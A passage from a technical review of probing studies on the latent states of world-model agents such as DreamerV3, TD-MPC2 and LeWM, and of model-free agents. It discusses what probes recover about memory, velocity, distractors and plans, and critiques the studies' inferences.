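Here $u_n$ is the layer's input. In the small maze, probes on this model did far better than probes on Dreamer, but the large maze remained difficult for every model.

Dreamer's $h_t$ is both the memory that the network passes on and the input to its predictions. In a state-space model, the running state $x$ is the memory, while the last layer's output replaces $h_t$ as the input to the predictions, so the researcher has to choose which vector to probe. Deng and colleagues expected the running state to contain more about the maze as a whole, and they probed it together with $z_t$.

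*Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (Samsami, Zholus and colleagues, 2024) found signs of the same difference in R2I, an agent that combines DreamerV3 with state-space layers. In tasks that need a lot of memory, learning could break down when the policy received $h_t$ and $z_t$, but worked when it received the running state and $z_t$. A probe on $h_t$ alone could therefore underestimate R2I's memory. R2I scored above the human player in the three smaller mazes. Samsami and colleagues measured rewards and did not repeat the probes.

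### Position, time and materials in Crafter

Two informal studies looked at DreamerV3 in Crafter, a survival game in which the player explores a large map, sees only the part nearby and collects materials. Nonaka, Imadate and Ogawa, in *Investigating the Understanding of Spatio-temporal Information in World Models*, did theirs for a 2024 university course. They trained DreamerV3 for 16 million steps and collected 9,712 samples of its latent states, with the player's coordinates and the elapsed time as labels. They then fitted ridge probes and small neural networks to $h_t$ and $z_t$ separately. At the end of training, the $R^2$ values on the held-out fifth of the samples were:

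| Part of the latent state | Position, linear | Position, nonlinear | Time, linear | Time, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_t$ | −0.003 | −0.005 | −0.002 | −0.005 |
| $z_t$ | 0.23 | 0.24 | −0.001 | −0.026 |

In the table, the recurrent state $h_t$ appears to hold no information about where the player is or how long the game has lasted. Nonaka and colleagues suggest that it holds this information in a nonlinear form, because the nonlinear probes improved its scores, but their numbers don't support this. For position, the nonlinear probe on $h_t$ did slightly worse than the linear one at both training stages they tested.

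A likelier explanation for the $h_t$ scores is that the recurrent state held no information from earlier images. Nonaka and colleagues passed "randomly sampled image vectors" through the model. If each image entered on its own, with the recurrent state reset, $h_t$ would have been nearly the same vector every time. A probe on a constant input can only predict the average label, which gives an $R^2$ just below zero on new data, as in the table. The 0.23 for $z_t$ would then come from what a single image reveals about the player's position, perhaps because some images include the edge of the map.

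In the short preprint *Distilling Symbols from Perceptual World Models*, Saldyt and Zand correlated each number in $h_t$ with the types of tile in the scene, such as grass, wood and rock. They found that information about materials was spread over many units. They give no sample size or overall score, and they show results only for $h_t$, although they had planned to study $z_t$ too.

Correlations with single units can't show how well the whole vector encodes a material, because a linear probe can be accurate even when each unit's correlation is weak. Suppose 100 units each have a correlation of 0.2 with the presence of wood, and the rest of their variation is independent noise. Each unit explains only 4% of the variance, but their average explains about 81% because most of the noise cancels.

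Saldyt and Zand also trained a variant with an extra sparse code, in which a penalty keeps most of the numbers near zero. This variant concentrated the information about materials in a single variable, and the agent's rewards were slightly lower.

Neither study tests memory as the maze does. The tiles that Saldyt and Zand tested were in view, and they mention tiles seen earlier only as part of what a perfect memory would include. Neither study reports a probe for the player's inventory. Crafter displays the inventory on the screen, so a probe that recovered it would not prove that $h_t$ had stored it. A researcher could test memory by covering that part of the image and checking whether $h_t$ still contains how many pieces of wood the player has collected.

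### A small subnetwork for memory

Sobotka, Ijspeert and Bellegarda (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, found that the trained network has sparse memory representations and small subnetworks, called circuits, that act on them. One such circuit kept the full task performance with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters.

They found the circuits with a differentiable extraction method. Methods of this kind usually multiply every weight $\theta_i$ by a gate $m_i$ between 0 and 1 and train the gates while the weights stay fixed:

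$$\min_m \; L_{\text{task}}(m \odot \theta) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

The first term measures how well the gated network still performs, and the second penalises open gates. Rounding the gates to 0 or 1 at the end gives a binary mask that keeps some weights and removes the others.

This sparsity is compatible with Saldyt and Zand's finding that the units correlated with materials are spread across $h_t$. The 0.16% is the share of weights sufficient for a task, whereas the correlations identify units that carry some information. A task may depend on one remembered fact while the recurrent state holds much more. If the extraction keeps only what the task needs, a probe for other variables could fail on the reduced network and succeed on the full one.

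Choosing which weights to keep is also a form of training. With millions of gates, the search might build a working circuit that the original network did not use. Sobotka and colleagues report that the circuits emerge early in training and that the masks can improve undertrained models. The early emergence suggests the circuits are real parts of the network, but the improvement shows that a mask can add ability. As with probes, running the same extraction on an untrained network would be a useful control. Sobotka and colleagues also used the circuits to edit the agent's behaviour, with an average success rate of 90%. This is harder to explain if the circuits played no part in that behaviour.

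### What reaches the imagined steps

When Dreamer unrolls its model, the images stop and only the recurrent state carries the past forward. Whatever the last real image added through $z_t$ has one chance to enter $h_{t+1}$. After that, $\hat z$ can't contribute anything new, because the model draws it from a distribution that depends on $h$ alone. For any true variable $Y$, such as the layout of the maze, it follows that

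$$I(Y; h_{t+k}, \hat z_{t+k}) = I(Y; h_{t+k})$$

A strong score for $z_t$ on encoded latents therefore does not guarantee a strong score on imagined steps. If Nonaka and colleagues' scores for $h_t$ were typical of normal play, the model would lose most of its information about the player's position whenever it failed to copy that information out of $z_t$ immediately. To test this, a researcher could give the model images in order, stop supplying them, and probe $h$ one step later.

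R2I makes it easier to separate visible from remembered variables, because its encoder computes $z_t$ from the current image without using the recurrent state. A probe on $z_t$ can recover only what the image shows, so any improvement from adding the recurrent state must come from memory. Samsami and colleagues made the same change to DreamerV3's encoder and found that it did not hurt performance.

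The maze's two targets would suit a test on unrolled latents. The walls don't move, so correct dynamics preserve the layout. A refitted probe for the layout can't gain accuracy by predicting movement, as it could with a moving object, and any loss of accuracy after $k$ imagined steps would mean that the state had lost the layout or encoded it in a form the probe could not use. Object locations relative to the agent change with every turn, so they would also test whether the dynamics function updates stored information. Pasukonis and colleagues probed only encoded latents, which had received every image.

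Most of the evidence from imagined steps is decoded images. *Learning Robust Dynamics through Variational Sparse Gating* (2022) tested DreamerV2 by giving it 15 frames of a scene with coloured objects and having it imagine the next 35, five times with the same actions. The decoded objects changed colour and their shapes became distorted. A wrong colour is stronger evidence of a fault than a missing ball, because it raises the pixel error over the whole object. But Dreamer's decoder is trained on encoded latents, so it may decode unrolled ones incorrectly, as a transferred probe might.

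*Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026) shows a similar failure of DreamerV3 in the Memory Maze. In an imagined sequence, the agent returns to its starting point, but the predicted view no longer matches what was there.

Samsami and colleagues trained DreamerV3 on a task that tests how long $h$ can hold a single observation, because the correct action at the end of the episode depends on the first one. DreamerV3 learned the task for delays of up to about 30 steps, whereas the maze probes did well hundreds of steps into an episode. In a maze, however, the agent passes the same walls repeatedly, and each pass can refresh the memory. The benchmark's score averages over walls seen recently and walls last seen long before. Sorting the probe's errors by the time since each wall or object was last in view would show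 how quickly the stored information fades.

Burchi and colleagues try to avoid this limit by storing part of the episode in the network's weights. During each test episode, the agent keeps training its dynamics on an equal mix of what it has just seen and old recordings. The encoder and decoder stay fixed. In a simplified two-dimensional maze of 15 by 15 cells, this raised DreamerV3's average score from 46.2 to 185.0, compared with 201.0 for a human player. The predictions also improved, as the divergence between prior and posterior fell from 114.6 to 66.0.

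An agent of this kind would be hard to probe with the methods above. Each episode ends with different network weights, so a probe fitted on $h$ in one maze may fail in the next because $h$ encodes the layout differently. The layout may also be missing from $h$ when the probe is applied and appear only when the adapted dynamics function is run forward to predict the next corridor.

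## Positions, velocities and distractors in Dreamer and TD-MPC2

The Memory Maze probes tested only latents that had received every image. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also tested what information remains in the latents after the images stop, in deterministic tasks that don't require long-term memory.

They trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on Pendulum, CartPole and Reacher, using either images or the true state as input. With four random seeds for each combination, this made 72 trained models. The models given the true state don't have to infer positions or velocities, so they show how good each dynamics function can be when perception is not an obstacle.

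### Latent rollout consistency

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a world model faithful if it meets two conditions. Encoding a state and then applying the dynamics function must give the same latent as taking the step in the real environment and encoding the result. Also, two different true states must never share a latent. Probes on encoded latents test for this separation of states. To test the dynamics, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider introduce latent rollout consistency (LRC), which compares unrolled latents with the encoded latents of the same moments:

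$$\text{LRC}(k) = 1 - \frac{\sum_e \big\lVert s_{e,k} - s^{(k)}_{e,k} \big\rVert^2}{\sum_e \big\lVert s_{e,k} - \bar s_k \big\rVert^2}$$

Here $e$ indexes the test episodes, $s_{e,k}$ is the latent encoded at step $k$, $\bar s_k$ is the average encoded latent at that step, and $s^{(k)}_{e,k}$ is the latent reached by unrolling from the start of the episode with the recorded actions. LRC is thus an $R^2$ for the whole latent vector, usually given as a percentage.

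LRC needs no labels from the simulator, but it depends on how the encoder arranges its numbers. In the earlier example of an object with latent $(p, v)$ and a dynamics function that leaves the latent unchanged, LRC is only 0.07 after five steps, although a refitted probe can still compute the object's position exactly. LRC can also be high when the latent contains no position. In the painted corridor, a latent that encoded only the colour would have an LRC of 100%, because the colour never changes.

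Numbers with a large variance also dominate the sum. If an encoder stored velocity in very small numbers, the dynamics function could lose it with hardly any effect on LRC at that step, and the error would appear later, in the positions.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested a planner that uses the true CartPole simulator, and the tests show how LRC and probes can disagree. They added random errors, of up to half of each variable's typical scale, to either the simulator's predictions or the encoder's output.

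| Fault | Linear probe on encoded state | Nonlinear probe | LRC after 30 steps | Planner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy dynamics, true state as latent | Perfect | Perfect | Falls | Falls |
| Noisy dynamics, nonlinear code | Poor even without noise | Perfect | Falls | Falls |
| Noisy encoder, exact dynamics | High | High | Collapses | Can stay high |

With a noisy encoder, each encoded state is only slightly wrong, and a probe can still decode it. But CartPole magnifies small errors, so after 30 steps the unrolled latent is far from the encoded one. The planner can tolerate this error because it replans from a new observation after each action. A low LRC therefore doesn't prove that the dynamics function is at fault.

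Trained models can show the same disagreement. In *world2vec*, Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) trained small world models without rewards and compared different numbers of unrolled steps in the training loss. For one variant on CartPole, increasing the number of steps from 1 to 20 raised LRC one second ahead from 0% to 86%, while the $R^2$ of a nonlinear probe for the true state stayed at 0.38. Training with more unrolled steps had made the latent predictable without adding information about the cart and pole.

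### What probes recover from encoded latents

In most conditions, the position errors of Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's nonlinear probes were 0 to 7% of the shuffled-label control's error, with little difference between models trained on images and models trained on true states. Velocity errors were 3 to 22% of the control's, and were consistently lower for models trained on true states.

Even an error of 22% is fairly good, since it corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.95 by the rough conversion from absolute to squared errors. A probe can therefore recover most of the variance in velocity from the encoders' outputs, but it is unclear whether the encoders capture velocity precisely enough for prediction.

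The percentages above are for nonlinear probes, though Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also fitted linear ones. These percentages show that the latents contain positions and velocities, but not that either is a weighted sum of the latent's numbers. The study has no probes on raw images or untrained networks, so the low position errors are weak evidence of what training achieved.

### Why velocity is harder

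Because a single image doesn't reveal speed, a model has to compare positions in successive images, and small errors in those positions grow during unrolling. Suppose an object moves at constant speed and the encoder locates it in each image with an independent error of standard deviation $\sigma$. The encoder estimates velocity from the first and last of three images, and the dynamics function then moves the object exactly as that estimate implies. The standard deviation of the position error after $k$ steps is

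$$\sigma_k = \sigma\sqrt{\left(1+\tfrac{k}{2}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{k}{2}\right)^2}$$

After 30 steps this is about $22\sigma$. If an encoder locates the cart to within a tenth of a pixel, the predicted position would be off by about two pixels, even with a perfect dynamics function. The error is worse for a pole near upright. The further the pole leans, the harder gravity pulls it over, so an error in its angle grows exponentially while the pole stays near the top.

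We should therefore expect accurate positions half a second later only if a probe can recover velocity very accurately from the encoded latents. Models that receive the true state start with much more accurate velocities. In CartPole, their normalised velocity errors were 0.7 to 2.3%, compared with 9.5 to 11.5% for models trained on images.

### After the images stop

In all three tasks, unrolled latents drifted from encoded ones faster in models trained on images than in models trained on true states. For the image-trained models, LRC was close to that of a baseline that assumes the true state never changes.

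For CartPole, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also trained image models that received the exact velocities of the cart and pole, which a small network combined with the image features. The models received the velocities only when encoding observations, so the dynamics function had to carry them forward by itself. To test the effect of less velocity information, they also cut the input of TD-MPC2 and LeWM from three images to one. DreamerV3 already receives only one image per step.

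| Input in CartPole | DreamerV3: LRC after 10 steps | DreamerV3: velocity error | TD-MPC2: LRC | TD-MPC2: velocity error | LeWM: LRC | LeWM: velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 95.2% | 2.3% | 97.4% | 1.2% | 100.0% | 0.7% |
| Images | 63.8% | 9.5% | 29.6% | 11.5% | 96.7% | 10.2% |
| Images and velocity | 37.9% | 8.1% | 80.8% | 1.9% | 99.6% | 1.3% |
| Single image | – | – | 27.7% | 130.6% | 79.4% | 130.4% |
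| Single image and velocity | – | – | 79.5% | 1.8% | 99.3% | 1.3% |

With a single image, the velocity probes did worse than the shuffled-label control, as expected if the latent contains no velocity. LeWM still had an LRC of 79% in that condition, probably because much of its latent encodes positions, which change little in ten steps (0.2 seconds).

Supplying the velocity raised TD-MPC2's LRC from about 30% to 80%, with either one or three images. The test episodes begin with the cart and pole almost at rest, so the velocities at the first step can't have given the model much information. The gain probably comes mostly from training, when every encoded latent gave the dynamics function an exact velocity to learn from. The gain didn't last, and after 30 steps the LRC of the TD-MPC2 model with one image and velocity had fallen to 5%, while that of the model trained on true states was still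 83%.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider say the velocity has no effect on DreamerV3, though their figures show its LRC falling from 63.8% to 37.9%. They suggest a mismatch between posterior and prior, because only the posterior receives the velocity. If the posterior starts to depend on exact velocities that the prior can't reproduce, encoded and unrolled latents will differ more.

The probe's error for DreamerV3 fell only from 9.5% to 8.1%, so the model seems to have made little use of the velocity. One possible reason is that the representation loss kept the exact velocity out of the posterior. Another is that reconstructing the current image requires positions but not velocities. Neither explanation has been tested directly yet.

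Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also applied probes trained on encoded latents to individual CartPole rollouts and plotted the pole's angle. For image versions of all three models, the predicted angle diverged from the true angle within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. Across the CartPole test data, prediction errors were largest when the cart or pole was moving fast. They don't report refitting the probes, so some of these latents may still have encoded the pole's angle in a different form.

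### Other causes of inaccurate unrolling

Images also encode positions in a highly nonlinear way. To study this separately, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained models on CartPole's true state after passing it through one to three invertible nonlinear layers. The input still contained the full state, including velocity, but LeWM's LRC fell with each added layer. Its position error was about 0.5% with one layer and above 1.5% with two, compared with slightly over 1% for images. The missing velocity is therefore only part of the problem, since models can also fail to untangle a state that their input fully contains.

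The training data matter as well. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from their own increasingly skilled play, but Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested them on recordings of random actions. An agent that has learned to balance the pole rarely sees it swinging wildly. Half of LeWM's training episodes came from a random policy like the one used in the test, which may partly explain why its LRC on CartPole images was so much higher than TD-MPC2's. Unfamiliar situations can't explain everything, because the versions trained on true states also learned from their own play and did well on the random recordings. But an image encoder may work less well in unfamiliar situations than a network that receives the state directly.

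In Reacher, Schmidt and colleagues found that LeWM's LRC one second ahead was 0 after training on its original dataset and 95% after training on random recordings. Both versions were tested on the same random recordings. LRC therefore depends on the data as well as the model, and a low score does not show that the architecture cannot predict accurately.

Schmidt and colleagues measured LRC one second ahead and found averages over the three tasks of 52% for DreamerV3 and 16% for TD-MPC2. They also measured how often the unrolled latent was closer to the correct encoded latent than to any of about 500 alternatives. This happened 53% of the time for DreamerV3 and 12% for TD-MPC2, compared with about 0.2% expected by chance. So TD-MPC2's unrolled latents kept some information about the particular moment, despite their low LRC.

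Schmidt and colleagues' own models reached an LRC of 96 to 98% on the same tasks. Computing the training loss over 10 to 40 unrolled steps helped, as did having the dynamics function predict the latent's rate of change instead of the next latent. They argue that predicting changes counteracts the failure to model velocity. However, their models trained on random recordings much like the test episodes, which gave them an advantage over DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2.

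In *Recovered or Memorized?*, Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested TD-MPC2 without requiring it to infer velocity from images. They passed a pendulum's true state through a fixed random network and trained TD-MPC2 on the resulting 32 numbers. They then fitted a linear map from encoded latents back to these numbers and applied it unchanged to unrolled latents, as with a transferred probe. They scored the resulting paths on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming that the pendulum stays where it started.

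| Prediction | 5 steps | 10 steps | 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, standard settings | 0.60 | 0.58 | −0.01 |
| Lookup of the nearest recorded observation | 0.47 | 0.28 | Below 0 |

The lookup repeatedly retrieves the most similar observation from a set of recordings and continues from there, so it shows how well memorised examples alone would predict. TD-MPC2 reliably beat it after 10 steps in six of the seven settings that Francisco and colleagues tried. After 25 steps, no setting did reliably better than predicting no movement. Training over more unrolled steps seemed to help at 25 steps, where the score was −0.42 with one unrolled step and 0.07 with five.

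To put the score of 0.58 in context, Francisco and colleagues ran the real pendulum equations with altered strengths of gravity, friction and the motor. With errors of up to about 65% in friction and even larger errors allowed in gravity, the equations gave a similar score of 0.59. TD-MPC2's predictions after 10 steps were therefore far from exact, but better than memorised ones.

The scoring compares the shapes of the paths and largely ignores timing, so a model that moved the pendulum along the right path a little too slowly would lose few points. However, the researchers fitted the linear map only on states with unusually fast rotation. It may translate ordinary states less accurately, which could explain some of the fall after 25 steps.

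### The pendulum's energy in a frozen Dreamer

Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, took a different approach to velocity. A pendulum without friction keeps its energy, which in the simulator's units is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{6}\dot\theta^2 + 5\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle and $\dot\theta$ the angular velocity. A quantity that stays constant while the pendulum swings can't be computed from the angle alone. If a latent state contains such a quantity, it must contain something about speed.

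Bao trained three DreamerV3 world models on 204 short videos of a swinging pendulum, without actions, rewards or an actor, and froze them. The search for a conserved quantity used no labels. It took the 12 directions in which $h_t$ varied most and considered every polynomial in them up to degree four. For a candidate $C$, the main criterion was

$$\text{ratio}(C) = \frac{\text{average variance of } C \text{ within one video}}{\text{variance of } C \text{ over all videos}}$$

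A conserved quantity has a ratio near 0, because it stays constant during one swing and differs between swings. Among the best candidates, Bao then favoured one that was related to the model's one-step changes much as energy is related to motion in physics.

The quantity found in each of the three models correlated with the true energy at 0.97 or slightly higher. On its own this is weak evidence of learning, because the same search on six untrained networks gave correlations from 0.17 to 0.91. A recurrent network with random weights still mixes recent images into $h_t$, which can be enough to compute speed. Some of the decodable velocity in Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's study could likewise come from the architecture.

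Bao's more informative comparison is with a damped pendulum, which lost 17% of its energy to friction with each full swing and so had no conserved quantity to find. In models trained on videos of this pendulum, the best candidate varied about 2,400 times more within a video, relative to its total variance, than in models trained on the frictionless pendulum. The search therefore doesn't produce a conserved quantity from just any data.

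When the frictionless models ran without images, the energy-like quantity began to drift. Bao then corrected the latent state at every unrolled step,

$$z \leftarrow z - \alpha\,\big(C(z) - C_0\big)\,\frac{\nabla C(z)}{\lVert \nabla C(z)\rVert^2}$$

where $z$ contains the 12 coordinates of the latent state and $C_0$ is the starting value of $C$. The correction moves the state in the direction that changes $C$ fastest, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the drift it removes. At the strongest setting, 0.4, the pixel error over 50 unrolled steps fell by 2.9%, 3.3% and 3.5% in the three models. Random polynomials of the same kind raised it by a median of 54%.

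In two of the models, none of the 20 random polynomials worked better than the energy-like one over the whole range of settings. In the third model, three of them did, and one cut the error by 22%. Bao has no explanation for this result. The search and the test used the same 52 videos, so the improvement on new videos could be smaller. Still, the results suggest that some of Dreamer's prediction error comes from the predicted pendulum gaining or losing energy when a real pendulum's energy would stay constant. The effect may be small because correcting the energy restores the size of the swing but not where the pendulum is in its swing.

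Bao's other measurements suggest a weakness in LRC. Bao moved the latent along each of the 12 directions in turn and found that directions with more variance tended to have less effect on predictions 40 steps later, with correlations between −0.26 and −0.41. This tendency had disappeared by 100 steps. LRC gives the most weight to high-variance directions, so it may understate errors in the parts of the latent that later predictions depend on. Small disturbances also grew to about six times their original size after 40 steps, which is consistent with errors in the encoded latent building up during unrolling.

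### Objects that don't affect the task

Dreamer trains its latent state to reproduce the whole image, including objects irrelevant to the task. In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, Hegde, Popov and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) tested the effect of such distractors by adding two moving shapes to each of six simulated manipulation tasks. In PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, the shapes were a dot and a sliding bar. In the five robot-arm tasks, they were wobbling grey boxes larger than the objects the robot had to handle.

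The models learned from about 200 human demonstrations per task. Hegde and colleagues built their own version of Dreamer, which was trained to reconstruct images and had a separate network that copied the demonstrators' actions. They compared it with LeWM, which has no decoder, and with RecWAM, which predicts future frames in the code of an image compressor. The compressor was trained to reconstruct individual frames and then frozen.

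Ridge probes predicted the task state (such as the positions of the robot's hand and the object) and the positions of the distractors. The table gives the probes' $R^2$ on held-out episodes, averaged over five seeds, with the task state first and the distractors second.

| Task | Dreamer | RecWAM | LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 0.56 / 0.03 | 0.64 / 0.79 | 0.54 / 0.00 |
| Lift | 0.46 / 0.81 | 0.56 / 0.86 | 0.26 / 0.00 |
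| Can | 0.79 / 0.01 | 0.84 / 0.61 | 0.64 / 0.00 |
| Square | 0.70 / 0.07 | 0.87 / 0.61 | 0.72 / 0.00 |
| ToolHang | 0.76 / 0.23 | 0.88 / 0.75 | 0.82 / 0.00 |
| Transport | 0.80 / 0.00 | 0.86 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.00 |

In Lift, where the arm must pick up a small cube, a probe on Dreamer's latent recovered the irrelevant boxes much more accurately than the task state. The reconstruction loss makes this possible because it gives more weight to large objects. At the same contrast, leaving out a box three times as wide and as tall as the cube increases the loss about nine times as much as leaving out the cube.

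But Dreamer had the same loss in the other tasks, where its distractor scores were between 0.00 and 0.23. Reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the latent state encodes distractors linearly. Dreamer's representation loss discourages encoding distractors whose movements are hard to predict, and the outcome may depend on how many pixels they cover. RecWAM's compressor had no loss for predicting the next frame, which could be why its distractor scores were high in every task. Hegde and colleagues don't explain why Lift was the exception for Dreamer.

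Hegde and colleagues rounded negative $R^2$ values up to zero, so LeWM's zeros may stand for negative values. In Lift, the mean squared error for LeWM's distractors implies an $R^2$ of about −0.08. The linear probe therefore failed, though a nonlinear one might still find the boxes. Hegde and colleagues also trained a decoder on the frozen latents of LeWAM, their own extension of LeWM. In the images decoded from its rollouts, the distractors were almost completely missing in PushT and either missing or in the wrong place in Lift.

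Hegde and colleagues argue that reconstruction wastes capacity on irrelevant details, but their probe scores give this only limited support. In Lift, the probe could not recover the distractors from LeWM's latent state, yet LeWM's task-state score was 0.26, well below Dreamer's 0.46. RecWAM had the highest scores in Lift for both the task state and the boxes. Averaged over the six tasks, its task-state score was 0.78, close to LeWAM's 0.80, even though its distractor score was 0.73. A latent state can evidently hold much irrelevant information without losing the positions that the task requires.

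## The same probes on agents without a learned dynamics model

MuZero, Dreamer and TD-MPC2 all learn a dynamics function, so their probe scores alone can't show whether that function affects what the encoder records. A model-free agent must also locate the ball to play Pong well. If a probe recovered the ball's position equally well from such an agent, learning to play would be enough to explain the result.

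### Labels from the console's memory

The labels for such a test already exist for Atari games. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, built the Atari Annotated RAM Interface, which returns the true values of a game's variables with each frame. An Atari 2600 game keeps its objects' coordinates, the score and the clock in the console's 128 bytes of working memory (RAM). The emulator that researchers use exposes all 128 bytes but doesn't indicate which byte holds which variable. To match them, Anand and colleagues consulted the games' source code, or machine code that enthusiasts had translated back into readable, commented instructions. They located and checked variables for 22 games.

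| Category | Variables | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Position of what the player controls | 39 | The paddle in Pong |
| Position of small objects | 27 | The ball in Pong and Breakout |
| Position of other objects | 124 | The ghosts in Ms. Pacman |
| Score, clock, lives and display | 49 | The oxygen meter in Seaquest |
| Miscellaneous | 70 | Which of Breakout's bricks are left |

Pong has six labels: the heights of the two paddles, the ball's two coordinates and the two scores. None of the categories covers velocity, but a researcher could compute it from positions in successive frames.

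Each byte can take 256 values, so Anand and colleagues fitted a 256-way linear classifier for each variable and scored it by F1. They trained on 35,000 frames, tested on 10,000, and left out variables that hardly vary. They also made sure that no frame appeared in both sets, though near-identical neighbouring frames may still have been split between them.

A classifier of this kind can read a position from a single number. If a latent state contains the position $x$, the classifier can give each candidate value $k$ the score

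$$kx - \tfrac{1}{2}k^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(k-x)^2$$

which is highest for the $k$ closest to $x$. But F1 gives no credit for near misses. Suppose a probe for the ball is exactly right a third of the time, one pixel too low a third of the time and one pixel too high otherwise. Its F1 would be about 0.33. If the ball is equally likely to be at any of 150 heights, the same predictions have an $R^2$ above 0.999. F1 scores from this benchmark therefore can't be compared with the $R^2$ values that Zhang reports for IRIS and DIAMOND.

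Most of the paper compares encoders that learn from images without rewards. Anand and colleagues propose training an encoder to match a frame with small patches of the next frame, and to tell those patches apart from patches of unrelated frames. With recordings of random play, this encoder scored an average of 0.51 across the games for small objects, while an encoder trained to predict the next frame's pixels scored 0.31. For variables such as the game score and clock, the averages were 0.87 and 0.76. Anand and colleagues attribute the pixel-predicting encoder's poor result for small objects to the few pixels they occupy. Lu and colleagues gave the same explanation for the ball that vanished from Dreamer's frames.

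### A PPO agent that wins at Pong

In an appendix, Anand and colleagues applied the probes to agents trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a model-free method. Each agent trained on one game for 50 million frames. The probes used recordings of the agents' play, with a random action inserted 20% of the time. The table gives the F1 scores for six games and the average over all 22. The last column gives the scores of a network trained directly on the labels, a rough estimate of the highest scores the encoder's architecture allows.

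| Game | PPO agent's game score | Always the most common value | Untrained network | PPO agent | Trained on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Breakout | 580.4 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,588 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Boxing | 93.3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.0 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Tennis | −4.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
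| Average of 22 games | – | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.78 |

The PPO agent scored below the untrained network in 20 games, tied with it in Asteroids and beat it only in Tennis. In Tennis it also beat the network trained on the labels, and Anand and colleagues don't explain why. They call the results preliminary and say the question needs thorough investigation with other policies and models.

The Pong result is a reason to read these scores cautiously. The agent won by the maximum of 21 points, which it could hardly do without some information about the ball, yet the probe F1 was 0.09. PPO computes its policy and its value from the encoder's output with one linear layer each, so the output only has to contain numbers whose weighted sums give good action probabilities and an accurate value. The distance between the paddle and the place where the ball will arrive might be enough. An untrained network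 has not learned to discard anything, so more of the original image may survive in its output.

In Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, the agent never scored a point, so it had no reward to learn from. Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem with a related kind of analysis in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. Their first results were inconsistent because the agents had not trained effectively, and they concluded that studying weak agents gives unclear results.

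The PPO agent also scored zero in Pitfall and Venture, and −10 in Private Eye. Without these four games, the averages are about 0.35 for the untrained network and 0.29 for PPO, so nearly half of the gap disappears. The remaining gap is still evidence that learning to play doesn't automatically make exact coordinates easier to read. Nobody appears to have run the same probes on MuZero, so the gap isn't evidence that MuZero would do better.

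### Future moves in a Sokoban agent

DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) is a model-free agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban well. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. DRC has three recurrent layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it updates all three layers three times before each move. It outputs only a policy and a value.

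Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained such an agent for 250 million steps and then fitted linear probes to predict two labels for each square. One label is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. The other is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Either label can also be "never", which is correct for most squares. The labels depend on the agent's later actions, so researchers can only assign them after the episode ends.

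The smallest probe reads the agent's 32 numbers for a single square and has 160 weights, 32 for each of the five possible answers. Bush and colleagues trained it on 3,000 episodes and tested it on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of levels. It did far better than the same kind of probe trained on the raw observation. Letting the probes read a 3 by 3 patch of squares improved the raw-observation probe a good deal but hardly changed the agent probe's results, so the agent evidently stores what will happen at a square in that square's own numbers.

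The raw observation is an easy baseline to beat, because a single square shows only what is there now, and even a 3 by 3 patch usually shows too little of the board to work out a route. Bush and colleagues ran a more convincing test in which they kept the agent still for its first five steps, giving it 15 extra updates while the board stayed the same. The probes' F1 rose over these updates. Since the observation had not changed, the improvement must have come from the agent's own computation.

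These probes recover a plan, meaning moves the agent has yet to make, rather than the current state. Sokoban's current state is fully visible, so a probe that found the boxes would only show that the network had kept their positions. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) give an idea of how a DRC agent divides its latent state between the plan and the current state. They sorted by hand the 96 channels (32 in each of three layers) of an agent that sees the board as pixels. Each channel holds one number per square.

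| What the channel encodes | Channels |
|---|---|
| Future path of a box | 20 |
| Future path of the agent | 10 |
| Several directions of movement combined | 29 |
| The very next action | 8 |
| Locations of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Nothing the researchers could identify | 21 |

Of the 96 channels, 59 hold paths and only 8 mainly hold the locations of things on the board, mostly the targets. Taufeeque and colleagues didn't need to train a probe to identify the path channels, because a path channel's activity is high at the squares where a move in its direction is coming. They measured how well each channel's activity separates those squares from the others. Some channels were good predictors of moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and others of moves from then until the end of the episode. The long-term channels matter when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions,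 because the agent can store the later push there without disturbing the earlier one. The detailed analysis covers one trained network, but automatic labelling gave similar results for four more.

A MuZero agent's dynamics function can take any five moves, including ones the agent would never choose, and return a latent state for the resulting position. DRC's path channels represent only the moves its own policy is heading towards, so a researcher can't use them to find where a box would be after some other sequence.

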